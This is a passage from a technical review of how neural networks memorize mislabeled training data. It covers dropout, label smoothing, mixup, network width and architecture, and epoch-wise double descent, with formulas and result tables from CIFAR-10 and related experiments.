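The size of the gain may depend on the weak baseline. Tanaka and colleagues' network peaked at 88.4% with 27% of labels wrong, while Baek and colleagues reached only 69.5% with SAM. The original SAM paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), reports 77.9% on CIFAR-10 even at 80% noise. So the low accuracies in Baek and colleagues' comparison come largely from their other training settings.

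### Dropout and other regularizers

Arpit and colleagues asked which regularizers interfere with memorization without harming ordinary learning. They compared weight decay, dropout and random noise, applying dropout and noise to either the input or the hidden units. They also combined dropout with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to change its prediction. They tested each technique at a range of strengths, training separate convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with completely random ones.

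They summarized the results in a plot with one curve per technique. The horizontal axis shows the final training accuracy on random labels, so points further left mean less memorization. The vertical axis shows the best validation accuracy of networks trained on real labels. A flat curve means that a technique can reduce memorization without lowering validation accuracy. For example, increasing its strength might lower accuracy on random labels from 100% to 30% while validation accuracy stays at 75%. If the curve slopes down to the left, the technique lowers both accuracies.

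Dropout gave the best trade-off, especially when combined with adversarial training. In the training curves, the techniques also ranked differently for random labels than for real ones, so they did not simply slow all learning by the same factor.

A likely reason for dropout's advantage is that networks store shared patterns more redundantly than individual wrong labels, though Arpit and colleagues did not isolate the reason. If a network stores one wrong label in a particular combination of three hidden units, and dropout disables each unit with probability 0.8, all three are active together in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of updates. A pattern shared by thousands of truck images can be spread across hundreds of units, about a fifth of which remain active in each update. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks the weights that encode shared patterns as well as those that encode individual labels.

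Adversarial training may help for a related reason. It discourages class boundaries that pass close to training images, and a network needs many such boundaries to give similar images unrelated labels.

The plot is limited as evidence about mislabeled data because the networks never saw correct and wrong labels in the same dataset, and because final accuracy after a fixed amount of training can't show whether regularization prevents memorization or delays it. Arpit and colleagues conclude that regularization limits the *speed* of memorization.

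### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a label that puts all its weight on one class with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution. With N classes and smoothing strength s, the target for class k is

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1 - s)\,y_k + \frac{s}{N},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the given label gets 0.91 and each other class 0.01.

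Smoothing therefore limits how confident a network should become, but minimizing the training loss still means memorizing the wrong labels. If a truck is labeled "automobile", a network that exactly fits the smoothed target still predicts "automobile". If it did this for every corrupted example, M would be 1. Any protection against memorization must come from how smoothing changes the course of training.

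According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues (2020) attributed the benefit of label smoothing to its partly correcting the labels and shrinking the weights. The second effect resembles the penalty on large outputs that Baek and colleagues found useful. If the smoothed target is 0.91 for the labeled class and 0.01 for each other class, a network can match it with a score difference of only ln 91, or about 4.5. Without smoothing, a larger difference always lowers the loss further.

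Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, show more generally that losses with a smoothing term become symmetric as the strength of that term goes to infinity. A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to the same total, whatever the network predicts. With a symmetric loss, uniform label noise rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the best prediction stays the same as long as the true class is still the most common label.

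*A Gift from Label Smoothing* cites later work in which smoothing blurred the predicted probabilities too much at high noise rates and could reduce robustness. This might happen because smoothing narrows the true class's lead over the wrong classes, which gives the network a weaker signal to learn from. At 80% uniform noise with ten classes, the true class leads each wrong class by 0.2 − 0.089 = 0.111 in average label frequency. Smoothing multiplies this lead by 1 − s, so s = 0.5 reduces it to about 0.056.

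### Mixup

The most detailed comparison on mixed labels comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, who proposed training on blends of images. Mixup draws two training examples at random and combines both their pixels and their labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \tilde{y}_i + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{y}_j.$$

In mixup, a blend of 70% truck and 30% dog has the target "70% truck, 30% dog". The method draws the blending weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 32, λ is usually close to one half, so most blends differ strongly from both originals.

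Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. They started at a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 after epochs 100 and 150. The table gives test accuracies and the share of training labels that the network fitted by the end, all in percent.

| Labels replaced | Method | Test accuracy, best | Test accuracy, final | Original labels fitted | Replacement labels fitted |
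|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Plain training | 87.3 | 83.4 | 99.95 | 99.7 |
| 20 | Dropout | 91.2 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| 20 | Mixup | 94.1 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 13.7 |
| 20 | Mixup and dropout | 93.8 | 93.8 | 98.1 | 15.0 |
| 50 | Plain training | 81.2 | 55.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| 50 | Dropout | 85.9 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 13.0 |
| 50 | Mixup | 88.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 | 14.3 |
| 50 | Mixup and dropout | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 12.1 |
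| 80 | Plain training | 63.5 | 26.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| 80 | Dropout | 69.1 | 64.9 | 70.2 | 13.6 |
| 80 | Mixup | 74.7 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 14.6 |
| 80 | Mixup and dropout | 76.0 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 12.3 |

The last column overstates M if the random labels came from all ten classes, as in the earlier experiments that the researchers followed. A tenth of the replacements would then be correct by accident. If the network fits these as often as it fits the original labels, at rate A, then

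$$\text{replacements fitted} = 0.1\,A + 0.9\,M.$$

For mixup with 50% of labels replaced, A is 0.942 and the share fitted is 0.143, so M is about 0.05. The same calculation gives an M between 0.03 and 0.08 for every run with mixup or dropout. Even without the correction, M would be at most 0.165 for these runs, compared with at least 0.99 for plain training.

In these runs, the network did not overfit the wrong labels within the training budget, even after two cuts in the learning rate. In plain training, it started to overfit them once the rate had become small, much as in Tanaka and colleagues' runs.

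Mixup also raised the early peak in accuracy, by 6.8 points with 20% of the labels replaced. On correct labels, mixup at α = 1 raised the same network's accuracy by 1.4 points, from 94.4% to 95.8%. The noisy runs used a larger α, so the comparison is rough, but mixup's ordinary benefit to generalization seems to account for only a small part of the 6.8-point gain.

With 80% of labels replaced, the network fitted only 81% of the original labels under mixup and 70% under dropout, compared with 99% in plain training. Test accuracy under mixup still fell 5.6 points from its peak, although M remained low. Combining the two methods reduced this fall to 0.8 points.

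### Why changing the input makes memorization harder

Without augmentation, a mislabeled image of a truck has the same pixels in every epoch. The network can gradually learn to associate the wrong label with an accidental detail, such as a bright spot in one corner. Augmentation changes the image each time, so the detail may be missing, moved or hidden the next time the network trains on it. Features that trucks have in common survive most changes, and correctly labeled images reinforce the link between those features and the right label in every epoch.

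Mixup disrupts the details of individual images especially strongly. A mislabeled truck might be blended with a dog in one epoch and a ship in the next, in different proportions, and the target changes each time. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues expected larger values of α to make memorization harder because the blends lie farther from the original images.

Mild augmentation is much less effective. Tanaka and colleagues randomly flipped their images and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions of each image. The network saw about 85 of these on average in 120 epochs, yet it still memorized almost all the wrong labels once the learning rate fell. A small shift leaves most of the identifying details intact, and every version carries the same wrong label. So the number of versions matters less than how much they differ.

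This comparison is indirect, because the two studies also differed in network, schedule and noise. A controlled test would increase only the strength of augmentation and measure clean accuracy and M after every epoch.

### Telling delay from prevention

*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) states that dropout, weight decay and data augmentation only slow memorization down. That fits the results for mild augmentation and weak weight decay, where networks memorized nearly everything. It is less clear for mixup and strong dropout, where M was still below 10% after 200 epochs. Those runs don't show whether M would have risen by epoch 1,000.

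Whether a regularizer prevents memorization or only delays it may depend on whether it changes which solution has the lowest training loss. With label smoothing or small image shifts, a large enough network can still minimize the loss by fitting every given label, so it may memorize the wrong ones if trained longer. With strong dropout or weight decay, fitting one more isolated label may raise the regularized loss. The solution with the lowest regularized loss can then leave many wrong labels unfitted, and longer training would not change that.

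*On information captured by neural networks* reports such an outcome for a different method, which directly limits how much information about label noise the weights can store. On MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, training accuracy was 20%, which is what a network would score if it predicted every true class and memorized nothing. To show the same for mixup or dropout, researchers would have to keep training at a low learning rate until M stopped changing. Baygorrea and Gomes came close to doing this with their 400-epoch runs.

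## Architecture and network size

A network's size and design also affect how well it resists wrong labels. Researchers study this by training different networks on the same data with the same noise. Most of these experiments measure how many labels a network can fit, or how accurate it is after training. Very few track M, so this evidence shows more about how much a network memorizes than when it does so.

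### Width and the capacity to memorize

Attri and Guth trained their convolutional network at eight widths on CIFAR-10 subsets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. The narrowest version had 2 filters in its first layer and the widest had 256. Networks of many widths fitted the real labels, but random labels required wider networks as the dataset grew. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels followed roughly

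$$\text{width} \propto n^{0.4},$$

where n is the number of images. Sixteen times as many images therefore required about three times the width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so it rose about ninefold, less than the number of labels. Attri and Guth stopped after 100 epochs, so some of the narrow networks might have fitted more labels with longer training.

Du and colleagues found that a transformer with 4 layers of width 256 memorized all the wrong sums in their addition task, while one with 8 layers of width 128 did not. They concluded that wider models memorize better, but the comparison doesn't separate width from total size. The number of weights in a transformer layer grows with the square of the width, so the deeper network had only about half as many weights in its layers.

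In Liu and Lu's modular addition runs, where networks fitted wrong labels first, wider networks fitted both the clean and the corrupted examples sooner. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be wider to fit the wrong labels. In one run with Adam and a weight decay of 0.001, a network with 2,049 hidden units was still too small to fit all the wrong labels, even though it had about 695,000 parameters for some 6,400 training examples. So the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a network can memorize its training set.

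### Why a larger network can memorize more and still generalize better

Arpit and colleagues found that two-layer MLPs trained on MNIST needed more hidden units to come close to their best validation accuracy when the training set included noise examples, even though a smaller network has less room to memorize them. With only real data, 4,096 units per layer were enough. The same pattern held for CIFAR-10 with random pixels, but with random labels on CIFAR-10 there was no relationship between network size and validation accuracy.

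Arpit and colleagues suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. Suppose a network is trained to label one image of a 7 as "1" and every other 7 as "7". In a small network, each hidden unit affects the predictions for many images, so a change that fits the wrong label also alters the predictions for similar 7s. A larger network can combine many units so that their effects add up on that image and nearly cancel on others. Arpit and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

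Liu and Lu's results fit double descent in model size better than a simple trade-off between memorizing and generalizing. As they widened their network, the error on new pairs rose and then fell again. Networks too small to fit all the wrong labels often gave the correct answer even for corrupted examples. The error on new pairs was high around the width at which a network could just fit every label. Wider networks still fitted every wrong label but answered more of the new pairs correctly. Liu and Lu argue that learning the rule and memorizing the exceptions compete more strongly when capacity is limited.

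Weight decay shifts this pattern towards larger widths. If a network is just large enough to fit the wrong labels, slightly stronger weight decay can prevent it from fitting them, which may improve its performance on new pairs. A much larger network may fit them anyway.

The benefit of size also depended on the activation function, which sets how a hidden unit responds to its input. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, accuracy on new pairs kept improving with width. Accuracy levelled off with squaring and GeLU. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of the latter two functions limits how a network can store exceptions without damaging the rule.

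### When larger networks do worse

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that with enough label noise, test loss rises again when networks become very wide. They call this the "final ascent" and observed it in two-layer networks on MNIST and in ResNet-34 and vision transformers on CIFAR images.

Their explanation starts from the variance of a network's predictions, meaning how much they would change with a new training set or new starting weights. They analyzed a linear network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. When the training set is very large compared with the number of input dimensions d, their formula for the variance caused by label noise is equivalent to

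$$V_{\text{noise}} = \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda_0}\right)^2.$$

Here κ is the ratio of noise to sample size, and λ₀ is the strength of the L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and is closely related to weight decay. The quantity $s_j$ is the squared length of the first layer's response to a unit input in direction j. Wider layers respond more strongly, so each fraction moves closer to 1 and the penalty suppresses less of the noise.

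For λ₀ = 1, the formula gives 0.21κ when the width equals d and 0.81κ when it is ten times d. For λ₀ = 0.05, the values are 0.71κ and 0.99κ. A strong penalty therefore reduces the effect of label noise much more at moderate widths than at large ones. Other parts of the error fall as the network gets wider, but if κ is large enough, the total error is lowest at an intermediate width.

The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, test loss followed the usual double descent at an L2 penalty of 0.0005, but rose again at large widths when Xue and colleagues doubled the penalty. The stronger penalty often lowered the loss overall, with the largest reduction at intermediate widths. More training data weakened or removed the final rise. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with 40% noise, the rise appeared when wrong labels depended on the true class but not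 when they were uniform.

Liu and Lu saw no final rise in networks of up to 4,097 units. This may be because their task has an exact rule, or because the rise begins only at larger widths. Xue and colleagues also based their main results on test loss, which can rise when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if it makes no more of them.

### A network that cannot fit certain wrong labels

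Architecture can rule out some kinds of memorization altogether. Liu and Lu's modular addition network normally has separate input weights U and V for the two numbers a and b. Its output is

$$f(a,b) = W\,\phi(U e_a + V e_b) + \mu,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ mark which numbers it received, φ is the activation function, W contains the output weights and μ is a constant for each class. In a variant with tied weights, U = V. The output then depends only on $e_a + e_b$, so f(a, b) = f(b, a) whatever values the weights take.

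This symmetry suits addition, because 5 + 10 and 10 + 5 have the same answer. But if the training set labels 5 + 10 as 15 and 10 + 5 as 72, a tied network can fit at most one of the two labels, however wide it is.

The effect on M can be large. Suppose the training set contains half of all pairs and 30% of its labels are wrong. About half of the corrupted examples then have their mirrored pair in the training set. For 35% of all corrupted examples, the mirrored pair has a correct label, so a network that fits every clean example must miss them. For another 15%, the mirrored pair is also corrupted, nearly always with a different wrong label, so the network can fit only one of the two. M therefore cannot exceed about 0.58 unless the network misses some clean examples.

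The other half of the corrupted examples have no mirrored pair in the training set, so a tied network can memorize them. It must then give the same wrong answer to each mirrored pair, so memorizing the label directly causes an error on new data.

Liu and Lu found that the tied network could not fit all the wrong labels when they were chosen at random, and its accuracy on new pairs changed irregularly with width. They then gave both orders of a pair the same wrong label. Once the network was wide enough, it memorized all of these labels, and its accuracy on new pairs improved with size. With the original random noise, stronger weight decay restored good accuracy by making the network less likely to fit the wrong labels.

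### Matching the true function or the noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, proposed a more general version of this idea. They hypothesized that a network is more robust when its architecture matches the true function better than it matches the noise. To define a match, they divide the function into steps and assign each step to one part of the network. The match is good if every part can learn its step from few examples:

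$$\text{Alignment} = \max_j\ (\text{examples that part } j \text{ needs to learn step } j).$$

A smaller value means a better match, and the hardest step determines it.

They measure a network's robustness by its "predictive power". After training the network on noisy labels, they train a linear probe on one of its last layers with a small set of correct labels, usually 10% of the data. Predictive power is the probe's test performance, which can be good even when the network's own output is poor.

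In one experiment, Li and colleagues compared three networks on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The correct label was the largest feature value of any node, and the noise replaced some labels with the largest number of links at any node. DeepSet ignores links, so it cannot compute the wrong labels. A "max-max" network takes the maximum over each node's neighbors and then over all nodes, which suits computing the correct label. A "max-sum" network sums over each node's neighbors, which is how one would count links, and then takes the maximum over all nodes.

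At high noise rates, all three networks made large errors. Using a linear model on their features cut the error about 10-fold for DeepSet and 1,000-fold for the max-max network, but barely at all for the max-sum network. Part of this advantage comes from the design rather than training, since features from an untrained DeepSet gave a percentage error of 0.00005, compared with 54 for an untrained max-sum network.

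Li and colleagues also built an image task, CIFAR-Easy, in which the label depends on the position of one pink pixel. This task suits an MLP, which has separate weights for every position and learns it from far fewer examples than a convolutional network. They then added noise that suits a convolutional network, replacing some labels with the class of the object in the photograph, which such a network is good at recognizing.

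The table gives test accuracy in percent after ordinary training, followed by the accuracy of a linear model on features from networks trained with DivideMix. DivideMix treats examples with doubtful labels as unlabeled and relies on networks fitting correct labels first.

| Labels replaced | MLP, ordinary training | Convolutional, ordinary training | MLP features, DivideMix | Convolutional features, DivideMix |
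|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 50% | 90.5 | 68.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 75% | 60.2 | 27.0 | 100.0 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 31.1 | 13.2 | 98.7 | 10.7 |

At 75% noise, the convolutional network's features were almost useless for finding the pixel, while the MLP's features still identified it perfectly. This supports the hypothesis, but at that noise rate most labels were based on the object, so the noisy labels also followed the more common rule.

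The DivideMix results are weak evidence about the order of learning. At 75%, DivideMix lowered the convolutional network's own test accuracy from 27.0% to 10.5%, as expected if the network had fitted the object labels first and DivideMix had treated them as correct. The evidence is weak because DivideMix also lowered the MLP's accuracy, from 60.2% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues trained their image networks until they fitted nearly all the given labels, and did not record which labels the networks fitted first.

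### Convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs on the same noise

Li and colleagues compared an MLP, a nine-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18, all trained from scratch on ordinary CIFAR-10. They drew replacement labels from all ten classes, so some were correct by chance. The table gives percentages, with test accuracy in the last three columns.

| Labels replaced | Correct labels, expected share | MLP | Convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
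|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 51.8 | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| 50 | 55 | 41.0 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| 80 | 28 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| 90 | 19 | 25.6 | 17.1 | 17.2 |

The two convolutional networks had final accuracy close to the share of correct labels, as in the MNIST runs by Baygorrea and Gomes. The MLP was much less accurate at low noise but more accurate at high noise, so the ranking of the architectures by final accuracy depends on the noise level. The architectures differed far more in the features they learned. With 80% of labels replaced and DivideMix training, a linear model reached 93.5% accuracy on ResNet-18 features and 38.8% on MLP features.

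*Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) compared ResNet-18 with a small and a large vision transformer on medical images. All three were trained from scratch for 50 epochs at uniform noise rates from 0 to 90%. On chest X-rays, the networks performed similarly. On images of tissue samples, ResNet-18 was more accurate, and its lead over the small transformer was statistically significant at noise rates from 50% to 80%. The large transformer's accuracy on the tissue images had fallen from its peak by the last five epochs, which suggests that it had begun to memorize wrong labels.

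These differences may not come from architecture alone. Khanal and colleagues trained the transformers with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00003 and ResNet-18 with SGD at 0.01, and used different batch sizes. They also did not measure accuracy separately on clean and corrupted examples.

There is still little research on transformers and label noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025) reports no earlier study of the subject, although Khanal and colleagues published one in 2024.

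In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorization without corrupting any class labels. They give every training image an extra random label and train a separate output layer to predict it from the network's features. That layer's errors do not affect the rest of the network. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training.

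When Becker and colleagues penalized features that allowed such predictions, the transformer's test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, but the test accuracy of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell. The two networks were trained on different datasets, so architecture may not explain the difference.

None of these studies compares when different architectures fit clean and corrupted examples. Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one MLP design. The closest evidence on timing comes from Bathula and Joshi, who found that effective rank peaked about twice as late in a vision transformer as in a ResNet-18. But effective rank is a poor guide to when memorization happens, and the transformer may have learned everything more slowly. A fair test would train each architecture on the same corrupted images, with settings tuned on correct labels, and compare M when the networks have reached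 the same accuracy on clean examples, not after the same number of epochs.

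## Test error over time and epoch-wise double descent

Many experimenters track only test error, which they can measure without knowing which training labels are wrong. Under label noise, test error usually falls while the network learns the true classes, then rises while it fits the wrong labels. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, it then stayed high, but in some longer runs with large networks, it falls again. Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall epoch-wise double descent.

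Test error is only indirect evidence of memorization. It can rise before the network matches many wrong labels, as it did on MNIST, or stay low after the network has matched nearly all of them, as it did in Du and colleagues' addition task. A rise also doesn't show which training examples the network has memorized. When test error falls a second time, the network may have unlearned the wrong labels, as in Doshi and colleagues' modular addition, or it may still reproduce them while it gets better at classifying new examples.

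### Second descents in image classifiers

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues first described epoch-wise double descent in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18s and five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% uniform label noise. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs on randomly shifted and flipped images, using Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. Most of the five-layer networks trained for 500,000 SGD updates, or about 1,280 epochs.

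With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, how test error changed during training depended on the width of the ResNet. Narrow networks could not fit the training set, and their test error kept falling. Networks of medium width could barely fit it, and their test error fell and then rose. In wide networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. With 10% noise, the final test error was sometimes lower than the first minimum, and in those cases stopping at that minimum would have produced a worse classifier.

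Among the settings for which Nakkiran and colleagues list a result, epoch-wise double descent appeared in all those with 10% to 20% label noise and in none without added noise.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the sequence by how many examples a training procedure can fit. They define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a procedure T as

$$\text{EMC}(T) = \max\{n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\}.$$

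Training a network for 500 epochs counts as a different procedure from training it for 50, and has a higher EMC. If the network can fit 20,000 examples in 50 epochs and 80,000 in 500, then on a training set of 50,000 its EMC passes the number of examples somewhere between epochs 50 and 500. According to the hypothesis, raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two are about equal, raising the EMC may lower or raise test error.

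The argument for this critical zone comes from double descent in model size. A network just large enough to fit its training set has essentially one way to do so, but a larger one has many, and training can find one in which the wrong labels do less damage. The argument is less convincing for training time, because the number of weights stays the same throughout training.

The hypothesis is also loose about where the critical zone lies. Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose ε and use 0.1. If a network fits every clean example, its training error is r(1 − M), which reaches ε when

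$$M = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

At a noise rate of 20%, the network must memorize half of the wrong labels to bring its training error down to ε. At 10% or less, it can reach ε without memorizing any, so this choice of ε can't be used to find when memorization starts in lightly corrupted data.

### Widths and noise rates

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) studied how much label noise a second descent requires. They trained ResNet-18 at several widths on CIFAR-10, with random labels on 0 to 10% of the images, and averaged ten runs per setting. They avoided CIFAR-100 because its original labels are more ambiguous, which matters when the added noise is small. The width k is the number of filters in the first layers, and the standard ResNet-18 has k = 64.

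| Width k | No clear second descent | Lowest error at the end of training | Lowest error at the early minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 32 | all noise rates | – | – |
| 64 | below 2.5% | 2.5–5% | 10% |
| 92 | below 2.5% | 2.5–7.5% | 10% |

With no added label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. At 2.5% noise, the bump in test error was about as large as its random fluctuations, so the threshold is approximate. The upper boundary probably depends on the training settings, since some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs with 10% noise had their lowest test error at the end of training.

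The EMC hypothesis allows test error to rise in the critical zone but doesn't require it. The noise threshold is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, though the hypothesis doesn't explain the threshold. Stephenson and Lee regard the threshold as a problem for the hypothesis because they read it too strongly, as predicting a second descent at every noise rate.

### Features that a network learns at different speeds

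Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause. In their account, a network learns several things at different speeds, and each one produces its own fall and rise in test error. If these come at different times, the total test error can fall, rise and fall again.

They worked this out for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features. Feature i has variance $\sigma_i^2$, true weight $\theta_i^*$ and step size $\eta_i$. The label noise has variance σ², and there are n training examples. After t steps of gradient descent from zero, the feature contributes approximately

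$$U_i(t) = \sigma_i^2(\theta_i^*)^2 a_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1 - a_i)^2, \qquad a_i = (1 - \eta_i\sigma_i^2)^t$$

to the test error. The quantity $a_i$ shrinks from 1 to 0 as the feature's weight approaches its final value. The first term is the error from what the network has yet to learn, called bias, and it falls. The second is the error from noise that the weight has absorbed, called variance, and it rises.

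One of their examples has a fast feature with variance 1 and weight 1.5, and a slow feature with variance 0.0225 and weight 10. Both have a step size of 0.05. With σ²/n set to 2, and leaving out the noise in the test labels themselves, the formula gives these errors:

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
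| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 16, the fast feature has fit most of the signal and little of the noise. It then fits more of the noise, and the total error rises until about step 75. The slow feature is still improving, which brings the total error down to a second, lower minimum. Eventually the slow feature overfits too. If its step size were about 44 times larger, the errors from both features would reach their minima together around step 15. The total error would then fall only once, to 2.12, lower than either minimum in the table.

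This model is underparameterized, with far fewer weights than training examples, so it cannot fit arbitrary noise in the labels. Epoch-wise double descent therefore doesn't require a model that can memorize its training set.

Stephenson and Lee's linear model has the same two terms for each feature. They assume that label noise affects only the fast features, so learning the slow ones late in training always helps. Heckel and Yilmaz spread the noise equally across features, but give their slow feature a large weight. If its weight were also 1.5, ignoring it would add only about 0.05 to the test error, and learning it would add far more noise than signal, so the error would not fall a second time. Both models therefore need a useful feature that the network learns slowly to produce the second fall. MNIST may have few such features, since a network learns to recognize most digits within a few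 epochs, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Removing slow features and changing the speed of layers

Stephenson and Lee tested the role of slow features by removing some of them from the training images. They split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, ordered by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. The largest components describe broad areas of light and color, and the smallest describe fine detail. They then trained ResNet-18 on images rebuilt from only the largest components. (They give the noise rate as 10% in one place and 20% in another.)

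The double descent weakened as they removed more components, and it vanished when they kept only the largest 100 of 3,072, which account for 90% of the variance. The network could still fit these training images, but its test error was higher. These results are consistent with fine detail driving the second descent. However, the test images kept their fine detail, and this mismatch with the training images could itself limit what a network gains from long training.

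Heckel and Yilmaz instead changed how fast different layers learn. They trained a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. Before training the smaller network, they calculated how its outputs respond to small changes in each layer's weights. The strongest responses came mostly from changes to the final layer, so they expected that layer to learn faster than the convolutional ones. When they gave the final layer a smaller step size, the double descent disappeared and the lowest test error improved. In ResNet-18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

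Stephenson and Lee did the opposite. At each stage of training, they replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of the weights it would reach if trained to convergence on the current features. This removed the double descent at every noise rate from 0 to 40%. It also lowered test error compared with ordinary training whenever some labels were wrong.

Both changes stop the last layer from adding a timescale of its own, either by making it learn at the same pace as the other layers or by keeping it fully trained throughout. Both also remove the effect, which is good evidence that the relative speed of the layers matters.

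But both changes may also affect memorization directly. A slower last layer might fit the wrong labels later. Stephenson and Lee's replacement is close to a least-squares fit, which can't match 50,000 arbitrary labels from the 512 features of a standard ResNet-18 unless the earlier layers have encoded those labels. Neither study reports M, so the curves don't show whether the networks memorized the same wrong labels with less damage or memorized fewer of them.

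### Clean and corrupted examples during the second descent

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, did measure the two groups separately. They gave about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three MLPs, with two, four and six hidden layers, at a learning rate of only 0.00001. They trained the deepest network for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million.

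All three networks fitted only the clean examples at first, until about epoch 100 in the two deeper networks and epoch 300 in the shallowest. They then fitted the wrong labels as well. During this second phase, test loss in the deepest network rose, then began to fall again around epoch 7,000. In the network with two hidden layers, test loss rose and did not fall again, and in the one with four it leveled off without rising.

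By the end of training, all three networks fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well. The second descent in the deepest network therefore didn't come from unlearning the wrong labels. Fitting all the labels also isn't enough to produce a second descent, since the other two networks did so without one. Test loss alone could have misleadingly suggested that only the deepest network had either rejected the wrong labels or fitted them completely.

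The experiment can't isolate the reason for the difference, because the deepest network also had the most weights. Kubo and colleagues consider their results consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' three size regimes, but the match is imperfect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error rose in medium networks and kept falling in small ones, whereas in Kubo and colleagues' experiment test loss rose in the smallest network and not in the medium one. Kubo and colleagues also judged the second descent by test loss, which doesn't always move with test error.

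### Smoothness around the training images

One might imagine that a network which has memorized a wrong label and still classifies new images well confines the error to a tiny region around the mislabeled image. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found the opposite in large networks. They measured how sharply the loss L changes when the input x changes slightly, averaged over the training examples:

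$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L(x_i, \tilde{y}_i)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2.$$

They also measured the loss farther from each training image by removing more and more of its fine detail. In most runs, they trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise for 4,000 epochs, at a constant learning rate and without regularization.

At the end of training, the loss was sharpest in networks just wide enough to fit every label, especially around mislabeled examples. In much wider networks, it was nearly flat around both clean and mislabeled examples. These networks confidently predicted the wrong label for a mislabeled image and for altered versions of it. Gamba and colleagues suggest that wide networks do worse on new images that resemble mislabeled ones, but make up for this by also fitting the clean examples smoothly.

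In networks wider than the threshold for fitting all the labels, sharpness (J) also went through double descent during training, like test error. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports a peak in sharpness, measured with respect to the weights, that coincided with the peak in test error and was clearer under label noise.

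But smoothness alone doesn't make a network accurate. Gamba and colleagues relabeled 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. As they widened the network, the loss became smooth around both clean and corrupted examples. Test error showed a second descent for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones. They compared networks of different widths, so the result supports their explanation of the second descent over training time only by analogy.

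### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided the network at its last layer. They call the activations that enter this layer the representation and the layer itself the readout. They repeated the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs at noise rates of 0, 10% and 20%, and examined about 200 checkpoints from each run.

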